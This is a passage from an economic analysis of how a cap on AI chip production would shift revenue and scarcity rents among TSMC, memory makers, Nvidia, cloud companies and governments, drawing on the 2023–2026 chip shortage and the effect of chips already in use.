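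The shortage is the most serious problem for the estimate. Tunguz quotes the chief executives of Alphabet and Amazon, who both said in mid-2026 that they lacked the capacity to meet demand. When buyers are queuing, a seller can raise its price a little without losing any sales. If Nvidia's supply really meets only 70 percent of demand, the price that would clear the queue is 43 percent higher at an elasticity of 1, and twice as high at 0.5. (Buyers in a shortage often order more than they need, so the true gap may be smaller.)

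TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, has given one reason a company might charge less than it could. He said he was "jealous" of the memory makers' margins, but that TSMC's customers would not survive if it suddenly raised its prices four- or fivefold. A supplier that thinks this way bases its price partly on what its customers will buy in later years. Nvidia may do the same. Its gross margin was 73.4 percent a year earlier and has barely moved since, although its revenue has doubled. The figure of 1.34, or roughly 0.9 to 1.15 for the whole market, is therefore more useful as a hint about long-run elasticity than as a measure of how buyers would respond this year.

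### The memory price rise of 2026

Memory makers raised their prices much more than TSMC did, which makes 2026 a rough test of how buyers react. PC Gamer reported that forecasters expected memory prices to rise by as much as 50 percent in the third quarter alone. Apple raised Mac and iPad prices. SK hynix chairman Chey Tae-won called memory prices "abnormally high" and said there were limits to how far they could rise.

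AI buyers showed no sign of cutting back. Nvidia's accelerators contain a lot of memory, yet its revenue rose 20 percent from the previous quarter in the October quarter, and its gross margin fell only from 75.0 to 74.8 percent.

This episode shows only that AI chip sales can keep growing quickly while an important component becomes much more expensive. It isn't enough to estimate an elasticity, because Nvidia might have sold even more if memory had been cheaper, and Apple's price increases don't show how many fewer Macs people bought. Memory is also only one component of an accelerator, so a 50 percent rise in its price adds much less than 50 percent to the cost of the whole chip, whereas a cap would raise the price of the accelerator itself.

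### The first year and later years

In the first year of a cap, buyers would have few ways to adjust. They could move some work to smaller models, but they would already have built data centers that need chips, and redesigning software takes time. Over several years, they could develop models that need less computing power, keep old chips running longer or drop projects that are no longer profitable.

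For the first year, Demirer and colleagues' estimate of 1.1 is a reasonable upper end for the elasticity of demand for AI services, and half of that is a reasonable lower end. Some estimates are near zero, which is hard to reconcile with how quickly users have moved to cheaper models. If chips make up between half and two thirds of the cost of AI services, the elasticity of demand for chips is between about 0.28 and 0.73 before any substitution of other inputs for chips. Allowing for a little substitution, a defensible range is 0.3 to 0.8.

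The long-run range is wider and rests on weaker evidence. If the elasticity of demand for services is between 1 and the 1.8 implied by the July spending figures, and σ is between 0.5 and 1, the formula gives an elasticity of about 0.7 to 1.5 for chips. This includes the market-wide range from Nvidia's margin.

If a cap held output a quarter below what the industry would otherwise make, the first-year range implies that AI chip revenue would be 7 to 96 percent higher than without the cap. After several years, revenue could be anywhere from 13 percent higher to 9 percent lower.

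## Which stage of the supply chain would collect the extra profit?

The revenue estimates above cover the whole AI chip industry. A cap would affect companies within it very differently, depending mainly on who holds whatever the cap limits.

A bicycle needs one frame and two wheels. Suppose a law limits how many frames a country may make, and buyers bid up the price of a bicycle by $100. Wheels are now plentiful, so a wheel maker that raises its price loses the order to another. Each additional frame lets a company build one more bicycle, so bicycle companies bid against each other for frames until the frame maker collects the whole $100.

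This happens because a bicycle needs its parts in fixed proportions, so a third wheel can't replace a missing frame. When inputs must be combined this way, the scarcity rent goes to whoever holds the input, or the legal right, that limits output. Others receive it only through contracts, bargaining or restraint in pricing.

### Rival chips need the same inputs

Designers would bid against each other in this way only if their chips needed the same inputs. The Institute for Progress (IFP), in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026), examined whether they do because of an American export rule. Since January 2026, the US government has allowed some sales to China of the H200, an older Nvidia accelerator, if the exporter certifies that the sales won't leave American customers with fewer chips. IFP concluded that making more H200s for China would almost certainly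 leave American customers with fewer chips.

Almost all leading American designs, including Google's and Amazon's, rely on the same TSMC packaging technology, and spare memory is useless without the capacity to package it. The H200, Nvidia's newer B200 and Google's TPU v7 also use the same type of memory stack. TSMC uses 85 to 90 percent of the same tools across its recent generations of processors, and SK hynix and Micron each make the memory for current and next-generation accelerators on a single process.

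An H200 has six memory stacks and a B200 has eight, so IFP calculates that making 100,000 H200s could delay 75,000 B200s. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that memory makers can't produce more stacks. But Nvidia seems to face this trade-off, because in March 2026 it reportedly moved production capacity from the H200 to its newest chips, Vera Rubin.

### Following an extra $20,000

Suppose an accelerator sells for $40,000, and a cap makes accelerators so scarce that buyers would pay $60,000. These prices are invented but realistic in size. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B200 chip costs about $6,400 to produce and earns a margin of about 80 percent, which implies a price of about $32,000 (*NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*). Of the $6,400, about $2,900 pays for memory, $1,100 for packaging and less than $960 for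 the processor.

For now, this section assumes that companies outside the capped stage keep their prices unchanged. If the cap limits the wafers that foundries may process for AI chips, designers would bid against each other for wafers and TSMC would collect the $20,000. The price of the processor in a B200 would then rise more than twentyfold. Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63 percent of spending on AI chip components in late 2025, but memory makers would get none of the extra profit, because an input's share of the cost doesn't affect its share of the scarcity rent.

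TSMC would also have to charge AI customers far more than it charges Apple for a wafer from the same production line. It could do so because nobody can turn a wafer of phone processors into AI chips.

A cap on memory stacks would instead give the extra profit to SK hynix, Samsung and Micron. Each of a B200's eight stacks would sell for $2,500 more, and the memory for one chip would cost about eight times as much as in Epoch AI's estimate. The three companies normally compete for orders, but with fixed quotas none could sell more by undercutting the others.

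If packaging is the limit, most of the extra profit would again go to TSMC, and the cost of packaging a chip would rise from $1,100 to $21,100. Amkor, an American company that packages chips with TSMC's technology under an agreement, would earn the same extra $20,000 on any chip it had permission to package.

Governments could also give each designer a quota of finished chips. Wafers, memory and packaging would then be plentiful, and Nvidia would keep the extra $20,000 on every chip in its quota. The wording of a proposal could therefore determine who collects the extra profit. For instance, Al Ramiah and colleagues propose quotas with penalties that could hit either foundries (through their lithography machines) or designers (through their software), so either TSMC or Nvidia might hold a quota.

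Under purchase permits, a cloud company would need a permit for every AI chip it bought. Designers could make more chips than the permits allowed, so competition for orders would keep the price at $40,000. If governments gave out the permits for free, each holder could buy a chip worth $60,000 at that price. A permit that could be resold would fetch about $20,000. But if buyers had no good alternative to Nvidia, it could raise its price to $60,000, which would make the permits worthless.

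If governments sold the permits, they would collect the $20,000. Chipmakers would sell fewer chips at the old price, so the cap would reduce their profit. Buyers would still pay $60,000 in total, because the permit's price comes out of the scarcity rent.

The 25 percent charge that the United States attached to H200 exports may have a different effect from a charge for permits under a fixed cap. The analysis firm TechInsights, in *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025), thought Nvidia might be able to raise its prices enough to cover the charge or more. But the decision that imposed the charge also let Chinese buyers compete for scarce chips, which pushes prices up. A permit charge would bring in no new buyers.

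### Two scarce inputs, or one dominant buyer

In the past only one input was scarce at a time, but in 2026 wafers, memory and packaging all are. IFP reports that demand for TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers was three times its capacity in November 2025, that Micron could meet only half to two thirds of its customers' demand for memory, and that TSMC's packaging was sold out into 2026.

Suppose a cap allows wafers for 100 accelerators, and memory makers can supply stacks for exactly 100. Extra wafers and extra memory would each be useless without the other, so supply and demand don't settle how the $20,000 is divided. TSMC could get $15,000 and the memory makers $5,000, or the other way around. If each side asked for $12,000, designers would have to give up some of their earlier profit or charge more than $60,000, in which case some of the permitted chips would go unsold. Cournot described the same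 problem between sellers of copper and zinc.

A small change in supply could upset any such division. If memory makers could supply enough stacks for 110 accelerators, competition to sell the surplus would push down the price of memory and leave the whole $20,000 to TSMC. The memory makers could end up worse off than before the cap, because the current shortage has already raised their prices. They could switch some production to ordinary computer memory, which is also in short supply, whereas advanced packaging plants have few customers outside AI.

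Wei, TSMC's chairman, told analysts in July that the company's bottleneck is sometimes in making chips and sometimes in packaging them, and that even testing machines had run short, according to the transcript of *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). In October he couldn't predict whether the gap between wafer supply and demand would widen or narrow, as 郑 (2026) reported in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*. If another input became scarcer, a cap on one input could stop binding, and the extra profit would then move to a different company even if the law stayed the same.

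Wei also welcomed a competing packaging technology from Intel. He said that packaging was limiting his customers' growth and that more of it would help TSMC sell wafers. A supplier gains when the other inputs its customers need become easier to get. Under a wafer cap, though, more packaging from Intel could not raise the number of chips.

A dominant buyer can also capture part of the scarcity rent. According to IFP, Nvidia has booked more than half of TSMC's main advanced packaging capacity for 2026. How much of the rent such a buyer can keep depends on what the supplier could earn from other customers.

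Suppose the cap limits memory, and AMD makes an accelerator that needs the same memory but would sell for only $50,000 under the cap, up from $40,000. AMD could pay the memory makers at most $10,000 extra per chip without losing any of its earlier profit. Nvidia would then have to offer only slightly more than $10,000, and would keep almost $10,000 of its own $20,000 price increase. If only Nvidia could use the memory, it would have to bargain with the memory makers over the full $20,000. Economists call this a bilateral monopoly, and price theory alone doesn't predict how the two sides would split the money.

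In the current shortage, suppliers have other customers. TSMC reportedly couldn't give Google all the packaging capacity Google requested in late 2025, so TSMC could probably have found other buyers for any capacity Nvidia gave up. This weakens Nvidia's bargaining position, despite its size.

### Contracts and redesigned chips

Long-term contracts can delay the transfer of profit. Suppose a memory contract lets the price rise by at most $500 per stack. After the cap takes effect, the memory maker collects $4,000 of the extra profit on a B200, which has eight stacks, and the designer keeps the other $16,000 until the contract ends.

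That could be fairly soon, since memory makers negotiate prices and volumes only about 6 to 12 months ahead, according to IFP. TSMC's customers reserve capacity two to three years before production, and some pay in advance, but a reservation doesn't necessarily fix the price. TSMC plans to charge 5 to 10 percent more for its advanced chipmaking from 2027, PC Gamer reported. A legal cap might also release suppliers from the volumes they had promised, and both sides would then have to renegotiate.

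Designers can also change how much of the capped input they use by switching to a different chip, since the proportions are fixed only for a particular chip. The B200 gets about 1.7 times as much computing power per memory stack as the H200, so a cap on memory would favor the B200. Nvidia could switch quickly, because TSMC's customers usually reserve capacity without committing to a particular product.

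In the illustration, each memory stack costs $2,500 more than before. If a designer can do the same work with six stacks instead of eight, its memory bill rises by $15,000 rather than $20,000, but the accelerator still sells for $60,000. The first designer to do this keeps the $5,000 difference on each accelerator. Once its rivals do the same, the same supply of memory is enough for a third more accelerators, so their price falls and buyers get some of the money back.

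Manufacturers can similarly get more working chips under a wafer cap by raising their yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. SemiAnalysis describes this as a way for the Chinese company Huawei to produce more AI chips without using more wafers. A cap on the number of finished chips would encourage designers to make each chip larger, unless the cap also limited total performance.

### Why a foundry might hold back

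A wafer cap would let TSMC raise the price of a B200's processor more than twentyfold, but TSMC currently plans much smaller increases. A 10 percent price rise combined with the largest planned premium for unexpected orders would add at most about $250 to the processor's cost. Some customers offer to pay double, but even that would bring TSMC less than $960 extra per chip. TSMC seems to be leaving most of the extra profit from the current shortage to other companies.

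One likely reason is that TSMC wants repeat business, as Wei's concern for his customers' survival suggests. He said on TSMC's July call that preparing a new chip for production at a foundry takes about five years. TSMC therefore could not quickly replace a customer it had driven out of the market. In 2024, the company similarly told Taiwanese media that its pricing was "strategy-oriented rather than opportunity-oriented", according to TechSpot.

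TSMC now has reason to help its customers grow because they will order more wafers later. A lasting cap would weaken this motive. If the law fixed the number of AI wafers, those customers could not order more, and TSMC would lose less future business by charging them as much as possible now.

High prices also encourage customers to find or build another supplier. Tesla and SpaceX have started their own chip plant project, Terafab. In October TSMC was discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity, on condition that TSMC operate the plant. TSMC's Wei said he had no intention of leaving business to others (张, *台积电法说会*). Established competitors can also benefit when TSMC charges more. *TSMC raises 2027 chip prices, giving Intel fresh pricing room* (Li, 2026) describes a debate over whether the planned increases will let Intel raise its own prices.

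Production licenses would protect TSMC from new competitors, so this reason to hold back would also weaken. It wouldn't disappear, because governments could give part of TSMC's quota to Intel or Samsung.

Political attention would probably restrain TSMC's pricing more under a cap than it does now. The governments that set the cap would know how many chips TSMC made and could easily see how much it gained from the cap. If wafer prices rose twentyfold, they might tax the gain or start selling the quotas. The charge on H200 exports shows that the US government is willing to take a share of the revenue when it permits a sale.

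Nobody can be sure how long TSMC's restraint would last, even without a cap. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cites supply chain sources who said the company had become increasingly open about its bargaining power by October. A cap that lasted for years would give it time to raise prices gradually.

If a foundry doesn't raise its prices under a cap, the scarcity rent goes to its customers. If TSMC kept its wafer price unchanged, for example, Nvidia could still sell each accelerator for $60,000 instead of $40,000 and would keep the extra $20,000. If Nvidia also held its price at $40,000, the gain would pass to the cloud companies that got chips, and they could charge AI developers more for computing power. A developer with a long-term, fixed-price rental contract might receive the gain instead.

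A seller that charges less than buyers would pay also has to decide who gets its product. Wei said that TSMC is skeptical of its customers' forecasts, which add up to an implausible total, and checks on the progress of their data centers so that chips don't end up in storage. Under a cap, decisions like these could be worth billions of dollars to the favored customers.

Large buyers may already get part of the rent through discounts. According to IFP, the H200 sold for about $30,000 to $34,000 on American online markets in early 2026, while some customers could reportedly get it for $17,000 to $19,000. But the H200 is an older chip that few customers were still ordering new, so discounts might be smaller for a newer chip in short supply.

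The table shows who would gain first under each type of cap and who could claim some of the money back.

| What the cap limits | Who gains first | Who can claim part of it back |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry wafers | TSMC | Designers with price agreements or better yields; governments through taxes |
| Memory stacks | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nvidia as the largest buyer; designers whose chips need less memory |
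| Packaging capacity | TSMC and other permitted packagers | Designers with price agreements |
| Finished chips per designer | Nvidia and other quota holders | Cloud companies with discounts; TSMC, if it raises its prices |
| Purchases, with free permits | Cloud companies and other permit holders | Nvidia, if buyers have no good alternative |
| Purchases or production, with permits for sale | Governments | Companies that obtain rebates or free permits |

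## Who kept the profits in the chip shortage of 2023 to 2026?

If extra profit goes to whoever controls the scarcest input, it should move when a different input becomes the scarcest. The AI chip shortage is a rough natural experiment because the scarcest input changed partway through. From 2023 to 2025, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) were the scarcest. In 2026 almost everything ran short, especially memory of nearly every kind.

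Nvidia took most of the gain in the first phase, even though it makes neither packaging nor memory. In the second phase, profit moved to the memory makers, as the theory predicts.

### 2023 to 2025: Nvidia gains the most

Nvidia's revenue was about $5.9 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. A year later it was $18.1 billion, and Morningstar attributed the growth to "insatiable" demand for AI chips. Revenue has grown more than sixfold since then, while margins have barely moved. The table combines Morningstar's figures for 2023 with Nvidia's published results for later years (Nvidia, 2025; Nvidia). Operating margin is the share of revenue left after production, research, sales and administration costs.

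| Nvidia's quarter ending in October | Revenue | Gross margin | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (adjusted) | $18.1 billion | 75% | 64% |
| 2024 | $35.1 billion | 74.6% | 62% |
| 2025 | $57.0 billion | 73.4% | 63% |
| 2026 | $115.8 billion | 74.8% | 67% |

The adjusted figures leave out some costs, such as employees' stock compensation, so the first operating margin is higher than it would be if calculated the same way as the others.

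TSMC controlled the packaging that Nvidia needed but gained much less than Nvidia did. Its revenue grew 36 percent in 2025, to $122 billion, and its operating margin rose from 45.7 to 50.8 percent, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited Q4 FY2025 Earnings Call*. SK hynix, a leading HBM supplier, had an operating margin of about 47 percent in the third quarter of 2025. Nvidia's operating profit that autumn was $36.0 billion, more than TSMC's and SK hynix's combined.

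As described in the previous section, contracts, a dominant buyer or restraint in pricing might keep a supplier from collecting the scarcity rent. All three fit this period. But much of Nvidia's profit may not have been scarcity rent. A scarcity rent should grow when a shortage gets worse and shrink when it eases, yet Nvidia's gross margin was between 73 and 75 percent in all four October quarters. That looks more like the steady markup of a company whose chips and software are hard to replace, and Nvidia could probably have charged it without a shortage.

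Some of the profit from the shortage seems to have gone to the companies that bought the chips. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, finance chief Colette Kress said that the hyperscalers' margins were growing. Jensen Huang, then chief executive, called renting out Nvidia's chips "insanely profitable" and said he had heard that buyers earned back their investment in less than a year. Nvidia has an interest in telling investors this, but the rise in rental prices since 2024 also suggests that owners of the newest chips did well.

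Nvidia can collect some of this money without raising its chip prices. It guarantees some smaller cloud companies a minimum revenue on part of a data center's capacity, which helps them borrow, and in return takes a share of their rental revenue above that minimum. If scarcity pushes up rents, Nvidia collects more.

### 2026: Profit moves to the memory makers

Samsung, SK hynix and Micron raised memory prices by 65 to 90 percent in the first quarter of 2026 alone, according to Culpan in *TSMC Clients Handed Price Hikes Across All Advanced Nodes*. By the third quarter, SK hynix had a higher operating margin than Nvidia or TSMC. Its operating profit was 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion, a margin of 80 percent, according to Nam (2026) in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*. Revenue had risen 328 percent from a year earlier, and operating profit 632 percent.

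The next table compares the three companies' autumn quarters, which end in late October for Nvidia and in September for the others. TSMC's 2025 margin comes from The Motley Fool's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), and its 2026 margin comes from 박's *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (2026). SK hynix's 2025 figures are calculated from its growth rates and converted to dollars at the 2026 exchange rate.

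| Company | Operating profit, 2025 | Operating profit, 2026 | Operating margin, 2025 | Operating margin, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $36.0 billion | $77.5 billion | 63% | 67% |
| SK hynix | $8.6 billion | $62.8 billion | 47% | 80% |
| TSMC | $16.7 billion | $27.4 billion | 51% | 59% |

Together the three companies earned about $106 billion more than a year earlier. SK hynix took about half of the increase, Nvidia 39 percent and TSMC 10 percent. TSMC's share of their combined profit fell from 27 to 16 percent, although TSMC makes the processors for nearly all leading accelerators.

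Micron also profited, with an adjusted gross margin of 84.9 percent in its fiscal third quarter, which ended in late spring, according to Insider Monkey's *Micron’s Gross Margin Just Beat Nvidia’s. Nvidia’s Memory Problem Explains Why*. Samsung is harder to compare because its overall margin combines memory with phones, televisions and processors it makes for other companies. But it took part in the same price increases, and TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in July that his South Korean competitor was making a huge amount of money.

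SK hynix's profit grew mainly because it charged more. Its operating costs (revenue minus operating profit) rose by 63 percent in a year, while its revenue more than quadrupled. If costs rose in line with the amount of memory it made, its average price rose to about 2.6 times its earlier level. The true increase may be smaller, since better production methods make memory cheaper over time. Nvidia's costs rose by 82 percent and its revenue by 103 percent, so it got only slightly more revenue for each dollar it spent.

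SK hynix is therefore the closest of the three to a producer under a cap. Its output could not keep up with demand, it let the price rise, and its profit multiplied.

### Nvidia passes on the cost of memory

In November 2025, Kress said that input costs were rising but that Nvidia was working to keep its gross margin in the mid-seventies, according to The Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). In August 2026 she lowered that target. She said memory prices had risen more than Nvidia expected and would go "even higher into next year". She forecast a gross margin of 74 percent for the October quarter and a low point of 71 to 72 percent for the quarter ending in January 2027. She expected the margin to settle at 72 to 73 percent in the following fiscal year, when price increases that Nvidia had already arranged would take effect.

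Nvidia's margin can fall without its profit per chip falling. Suppose it has revenue of 100 and production costs of 25, for a gross profit of 75. If more expensive memory raises its costs to 28.5, its gross profit falls to 71.5 and its margin to 71.5 percent, the middle of the forecast for January. If it then raises prices by 3.5 to cover the increase, its gross profit returns to 75. Its margin rises only to 72.5 percent, the middle of the forecast for next year, because the same profit is a smaller share of a higher price.

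Nvidia's forecast is thus consistent with passing on the extra cost dollar for dollar, without adding any profit. The match could be a coincidence, since Kress expected memory prices to keep rising and Nvidia's mix of products is changing. To keep its margin at 75 percent, Nvidia would have to raise prices by 14 instead of 3.5.

If this is right, Nvidia loses some profit for a few months, and then its customers pay for the memory makers' gain. This resembles the earlier bicycle example, with memory in place of the frames.

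The price increases have begun to reach those customers. Some learned that AI servers would cost over 15 percent more because of memory, according to Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027*. In November, Shilov (2026) reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that rising costs had led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the coming fiscal year.

So far the damage to Nvidia has been small, and its margin in the October quarter beat its forecast. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company expects revenue of $130 billion in the January quarter. Even at a margin of 71.5 percent, its gross profit would be $93 billion, up from about $87 billion in the October quarter.

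### Why didn't TSMC charge more?

TSMC was also short of capacity in 2026. When an analyst asked in July whether demand for its most advanced processors exceeded supply by 30 to 50 percent or more, Wei said the gap was "very big", began to compare it with the gap in memory chips, and then stopped himself. Scarcity alone therefore doesn't explain why memory prices rose so much faster than TSMC's.

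On the same call, TSMC's chairman envied memory makers their margin, which he put at 86 percent, and joked that he would be happy with 68 percent, the same digits reversed. TSMC's own gross margin that quarter was 67.7 percent. He said that TSMC's margin only had to be high enough to pay for long-term expansion. He ruled out a sudden four- or fivefold price rise because, he said, customers could not survive it.

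Nvidia could probably survive paying TSMC five times as much, even without passing any of the cost on. Analysts estimate that it will pay TSMC about $33 billion in 2026, or 22 percent of the foundry's revenue, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Plans Up to 10% Price Hikes in 2027* (2026). Paying five times as much would add $132 billion. Nvidia's revenue over its last four quarters was about $362 billion, including $68.1 billion in the quarter ending in January (Nvidia, 2026) and $81.6 billion in the quarter ending in April (Nvidia, 2026). At a gross margin of about 75 percent, its gross profit was roughly $270 billion, so it would still be very profitable after absorbing the increase.

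Wei's argument is stronger for TSMC's other customers. Smartphone chips brought in 22 percent of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and their sales fell 4 percent from the previous quarter while sales of high-performance chips rose 20 percent. Wei said that rising component prices were already hurting consumer products. But TSMC could charge AI companies more without charging phone makers more, and its planned surcharge on unexpected orders of high-performance chips does this on a small scale. His statement is therefore better evidence of how TSMC wants to treat its customers than of how much AI companies could pay.

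TSMC also raised prices, but much more slowly than the memory makers. In June Culpan reported that TSMC's senior managers had been telling sales teams since early 2026 to find ways to charge more, after seeing how much the memory makers were earning. The increases were mostly between 5 and 10 percent and covered every process at 7 nanometers or below. These processes brought in three quarters of TSMC's wafer revenue.

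The timing is less clear. Culpan wrote that some customers were already paying more in June. TrendForce, citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, reported a month later that TSMC would wait until 2027 to give customers time to prepare. TSMC may have given customers different terms, which could also explain why Culpan's sources gave him conflicting figures.

Either way, the increases would matter little to Nvidia. A 10 percent price increase on everything it buys from TSMC would cost it $3.3 billion a year, less than 1 percent of its revenue. The increases matter more to TSMC. Culpan estimated that an average price rise of 5 percent in the second half of 2026 could add two percentage points or more to TSMC's gross margin for the full year.

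TSMC's margins had improved a lot before then. Its gross margin rose from 59.5 percent in the third quarter of 2025 (*Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2025) to 67.7 percent in the second quarter of 2026. TSMC attributed the latest part of that rise mainly to lower costs and busier plants. The margin slipped to 66.4 percent the next quarter because TSMC was shipping more chips from its new 2-nanometer process, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026). TSMC has profited from the AI boom mostly by making more chips, and more efficiently, which a cap on its AI wafers would prevent.

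Memory makers probably had less reason than TSMC to avoid raising prices. TSMC wants repeat business from the chip designers it works with, but ordinary memory is much more standardized. Buyers can switch between three large suppliers and expect prices to follow the market, so a memory maker that raises its price along with the others has weaker customer relationships to damage.

### How a cap would differ from the shortage

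The shortage made some chip suppliers far richer, but a cap would not necessarily do the same. The most important difference is that production kept growing during the shortage. SK hynix earned high prices on a larger amount of memory, while a cap would limit that amount. If it had made only as much as a year earlier and still charged 2026 prices, its quarterly operating profit would have been about $39 billion, again using its costs as a rough measure of output. That is more than four times what it earned in 2025, but $24 billion less than it actually earned. A real freeze would have pushed prices up further and made up some of that $24 billion.

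The same calculation for Nvidia gives an operating profit of $42.5 billion, compared with $77.5 billion in reality and $36.0 billion a year earlier. Nvidia's growth has come almost entirely from selling more. (The calculation overstates the growth in its output, because the rise in its costs includes more expensive memory.)

Nvidia has grown by selling more powerful systems as well as more chips. Its revenue from a data center that uses one gigawatt of power has risen from about $18 billion with its Hopper generation to $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin, the newest. Vera Rubin systems are more powerful and include more of Nvidia's networking equipment and other processors. Only a cap on total performance would stop this kind of growth.

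Demand also rose during the shortage, whereas the training limits proposed by Scher and colleagues could reduce it. Most of the increase in memory prices came from new demand that producers could not meet, so a cap in a stagnant market might raise prices very little.

Nvidia's August forecast also gives a better idea of how tight its market was. Customers' plans implied that demand for its products would double in the next fiscal year, while Nvidia expected to supply about 70 percent more, enough to meet about 85 percent of demand (170 out of 200). The earlier estimates relied on Chen's report that supply meets only 70 percent of demand, but that figure is probably the growth rate of supply, mistaken for the share of demand met. The correction lowers the estimated price that would clear the queue from 43 percent above today's to about 18 percent above it at an elasticity of 1, and from twice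 today's to 38 percent above it at an elasticity of 0.5. Nvidia is still charging less than buyers would pay, but the gap may be smaller than the earlier estimates suggested.

#### Profits from ordinary memory

The operating margin of 80 percent covers all of SK hynix, which sells much more than HBM. Nam reported that sharply higher sales of ordinary server memory and data-center storage also contributed to the company's growth. Without separate figures, there's no way to tell how much it earned from the memory inside AI accelerators.

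This would matter under a cap because profits from ordinary memory could fall. Kress said that AI construction was causing much of the memory shortage. One reason is that HBM and ordinary memory compete for the same factories. If governments capped AI chips, memory makers would sell less HBM and could use the spare capacity to make ordinary memory. Data centers with fewer accelerators would also need less ordinary memory. Both changes would probably lower its price.

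Even a cap on memory stacks, which should favor SK hynix, Samsung and Micron, could therefore cost them money elsewhere. The stacks might become more expensive while prices for everything else the three companies make fell back to normal. TSMC would have a similar problem with any server processors it sold alongside AI chips.

#### Contracts and expectations

Memory contracts have become longer since the shortage began. SK hynix has sold more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028 under long-term agreements with 14 large cloud companies. Nvidia has committed to buying up to $160 billion of memory, some of it from SK hynix, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. If these contracts fix prices as well as volumes, much of memory makers' gain from a cap would come only after the contracts expire.

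Suppliers also treated the shortage as temporary, since they were all building new capacity, but none expected it to end soon. SK hynix expects memory to stay scarce through 2030. Nvidia expects supply to limit its sales until at least January 2028, and TSMC's Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030. TSMC has kept its prices down even while expecting several more years of strong demand, which suggests that its restraint isn't just a response to a passing shortage and could last for some time under a cap.

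Nvidia supports part of its own demand. It has invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI companies, and it guarantees some of their data center spending because the companies are growing faster than lenders will finance. Kress expected about a quarter of next year's business to come from AI companies that need such help. These investments and guarantees aren't part of the cost of making a chip, so they don't reduce Nvidia's gross margin, but Nvidia will lose money on them if the AI companies fail. Under a cap, Nvidia would have fewer chips to sell and could choose customers who don't need its support.

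## Would chips already in use eat into the gains?

AI chips last for years, so each year's output competes with chips already sold. A cloud company that finds new chips too expensive can keep its old ones running or rent someone else's. OPEC's members don't face this competition, except from oil in storage, because drivers burn the oil they buy. A cap on production doesn't reduce the installed base, meaning the chips already sold and still in use. The revenue estimates so far have left it out.

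### Halving sales doesn't halve supply

Suppose 10 chips are in use, none wears out, and manufacturers would add 5 equally good ones this year, for a total of 15. If a cap halves output to 2.5, sales fall by 50 percent, but the total in use is 12.5 instead of 15, only about 17 percent lower.

The rent for a chip depends on how many chips are in use. If demand for computing has an elasticity of 0.5, rents rise by 44 percent, because the old total is 1.2 times the new one and an elasticity of 0.5 means squaring that ratio. If chip prices follow current rents, manufacturers sell half as many chips at 1.44 times the price, and their revenue falls by 28 percent. With no installed base, halving sales would have doubled their revenue.

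The owners of the 10 old chips do much better than manufacturers. If each chip was worth 1 before the cap, the value of their chips rises from 10 to 14.4, while manufacturers' revenue falls from 5 to 3.6. Most of these owners are large cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

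Small cuts can lose revenue too. If manufacturers in the example make 1 percent fewer chips, the total in use falls by only a third of 1 percent, because new chips are a third of the total. The price still has to rise by more than 1 percent to make up for the lost sales, and it does so only if the elasticity is below one third. In general, a small cut raises revenue if:

elasticity < new output ÷ total in use

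For a good that buyers use up at once, the right-hand side is 1, which gives the ordinary condition that demand be inelastic.

### How large is the installed base?

With an installed base of 10 and output of 5, the stock of chips grows by 50 percent a year. The real stock has grown much faster. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power tripled in 2025. If owners retired few chips, about two thirds of the total at the end of the year was new. That total was more than 15 million H100 equivalents (the number of H100s that would match its performance), according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

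The table shows what halving output would do in each case, again at an elasticity of 0.5.

| | Stock grows 50 percent | Stock triples, as in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Old chips | 10 | 10 |
| New chips without a cap | 5 | 20 |
| Total in use with output halved | 12.5 | 20 |
| Change in rents | +44% | +125% |
| Change in revenue from new chips | −28% | +12.5% |
| A small cut raises revenue if elasticity is below | 1/3 | 2/3 |

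The earlier revenue estimates need correcting because they applied the first-year elasticity of 0.3 to 0.8 only to new chips. That elasticity came from customers' use of AI services, so it applies to all chips in use. With new and existing chips in their 2025 proportions, a cap a quarter below uncapped output would reduce the total in use by a sixth. If chip prices followed current rents, first-year chip revenue would be between 6 percent lower and 38 percent higher than without the cap. The uncorrected estimates were 7 to 96 percent higher than without the cap.

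Gross profit would hold up better, because manufacturers would save the cost of the chips they didn't make. At a gross margin of 75 percent, it would range from roughly unchanged to 59 percent higher.

If a cap started later, there would probably be more chips already in use relative to output. In June, JPMorgan estimated that AI chip shipments would rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027 (Parekh 2026, *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*). On those figures, chips shipped in 2027 would make up less than half of the AI chips in use, even without counting those sold before 2025. Their share of computing power would be higher because newer chips are faster.

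The cap itself would also reduce new chips' share of the total. If it froze output at 20 after the tripling in the table, new chips would make up 40 percent of the total a year later and 29 percent the year after that. Tightening the cap further would then be less likely to raise that year's revenue.

### How long does an AI chip last?

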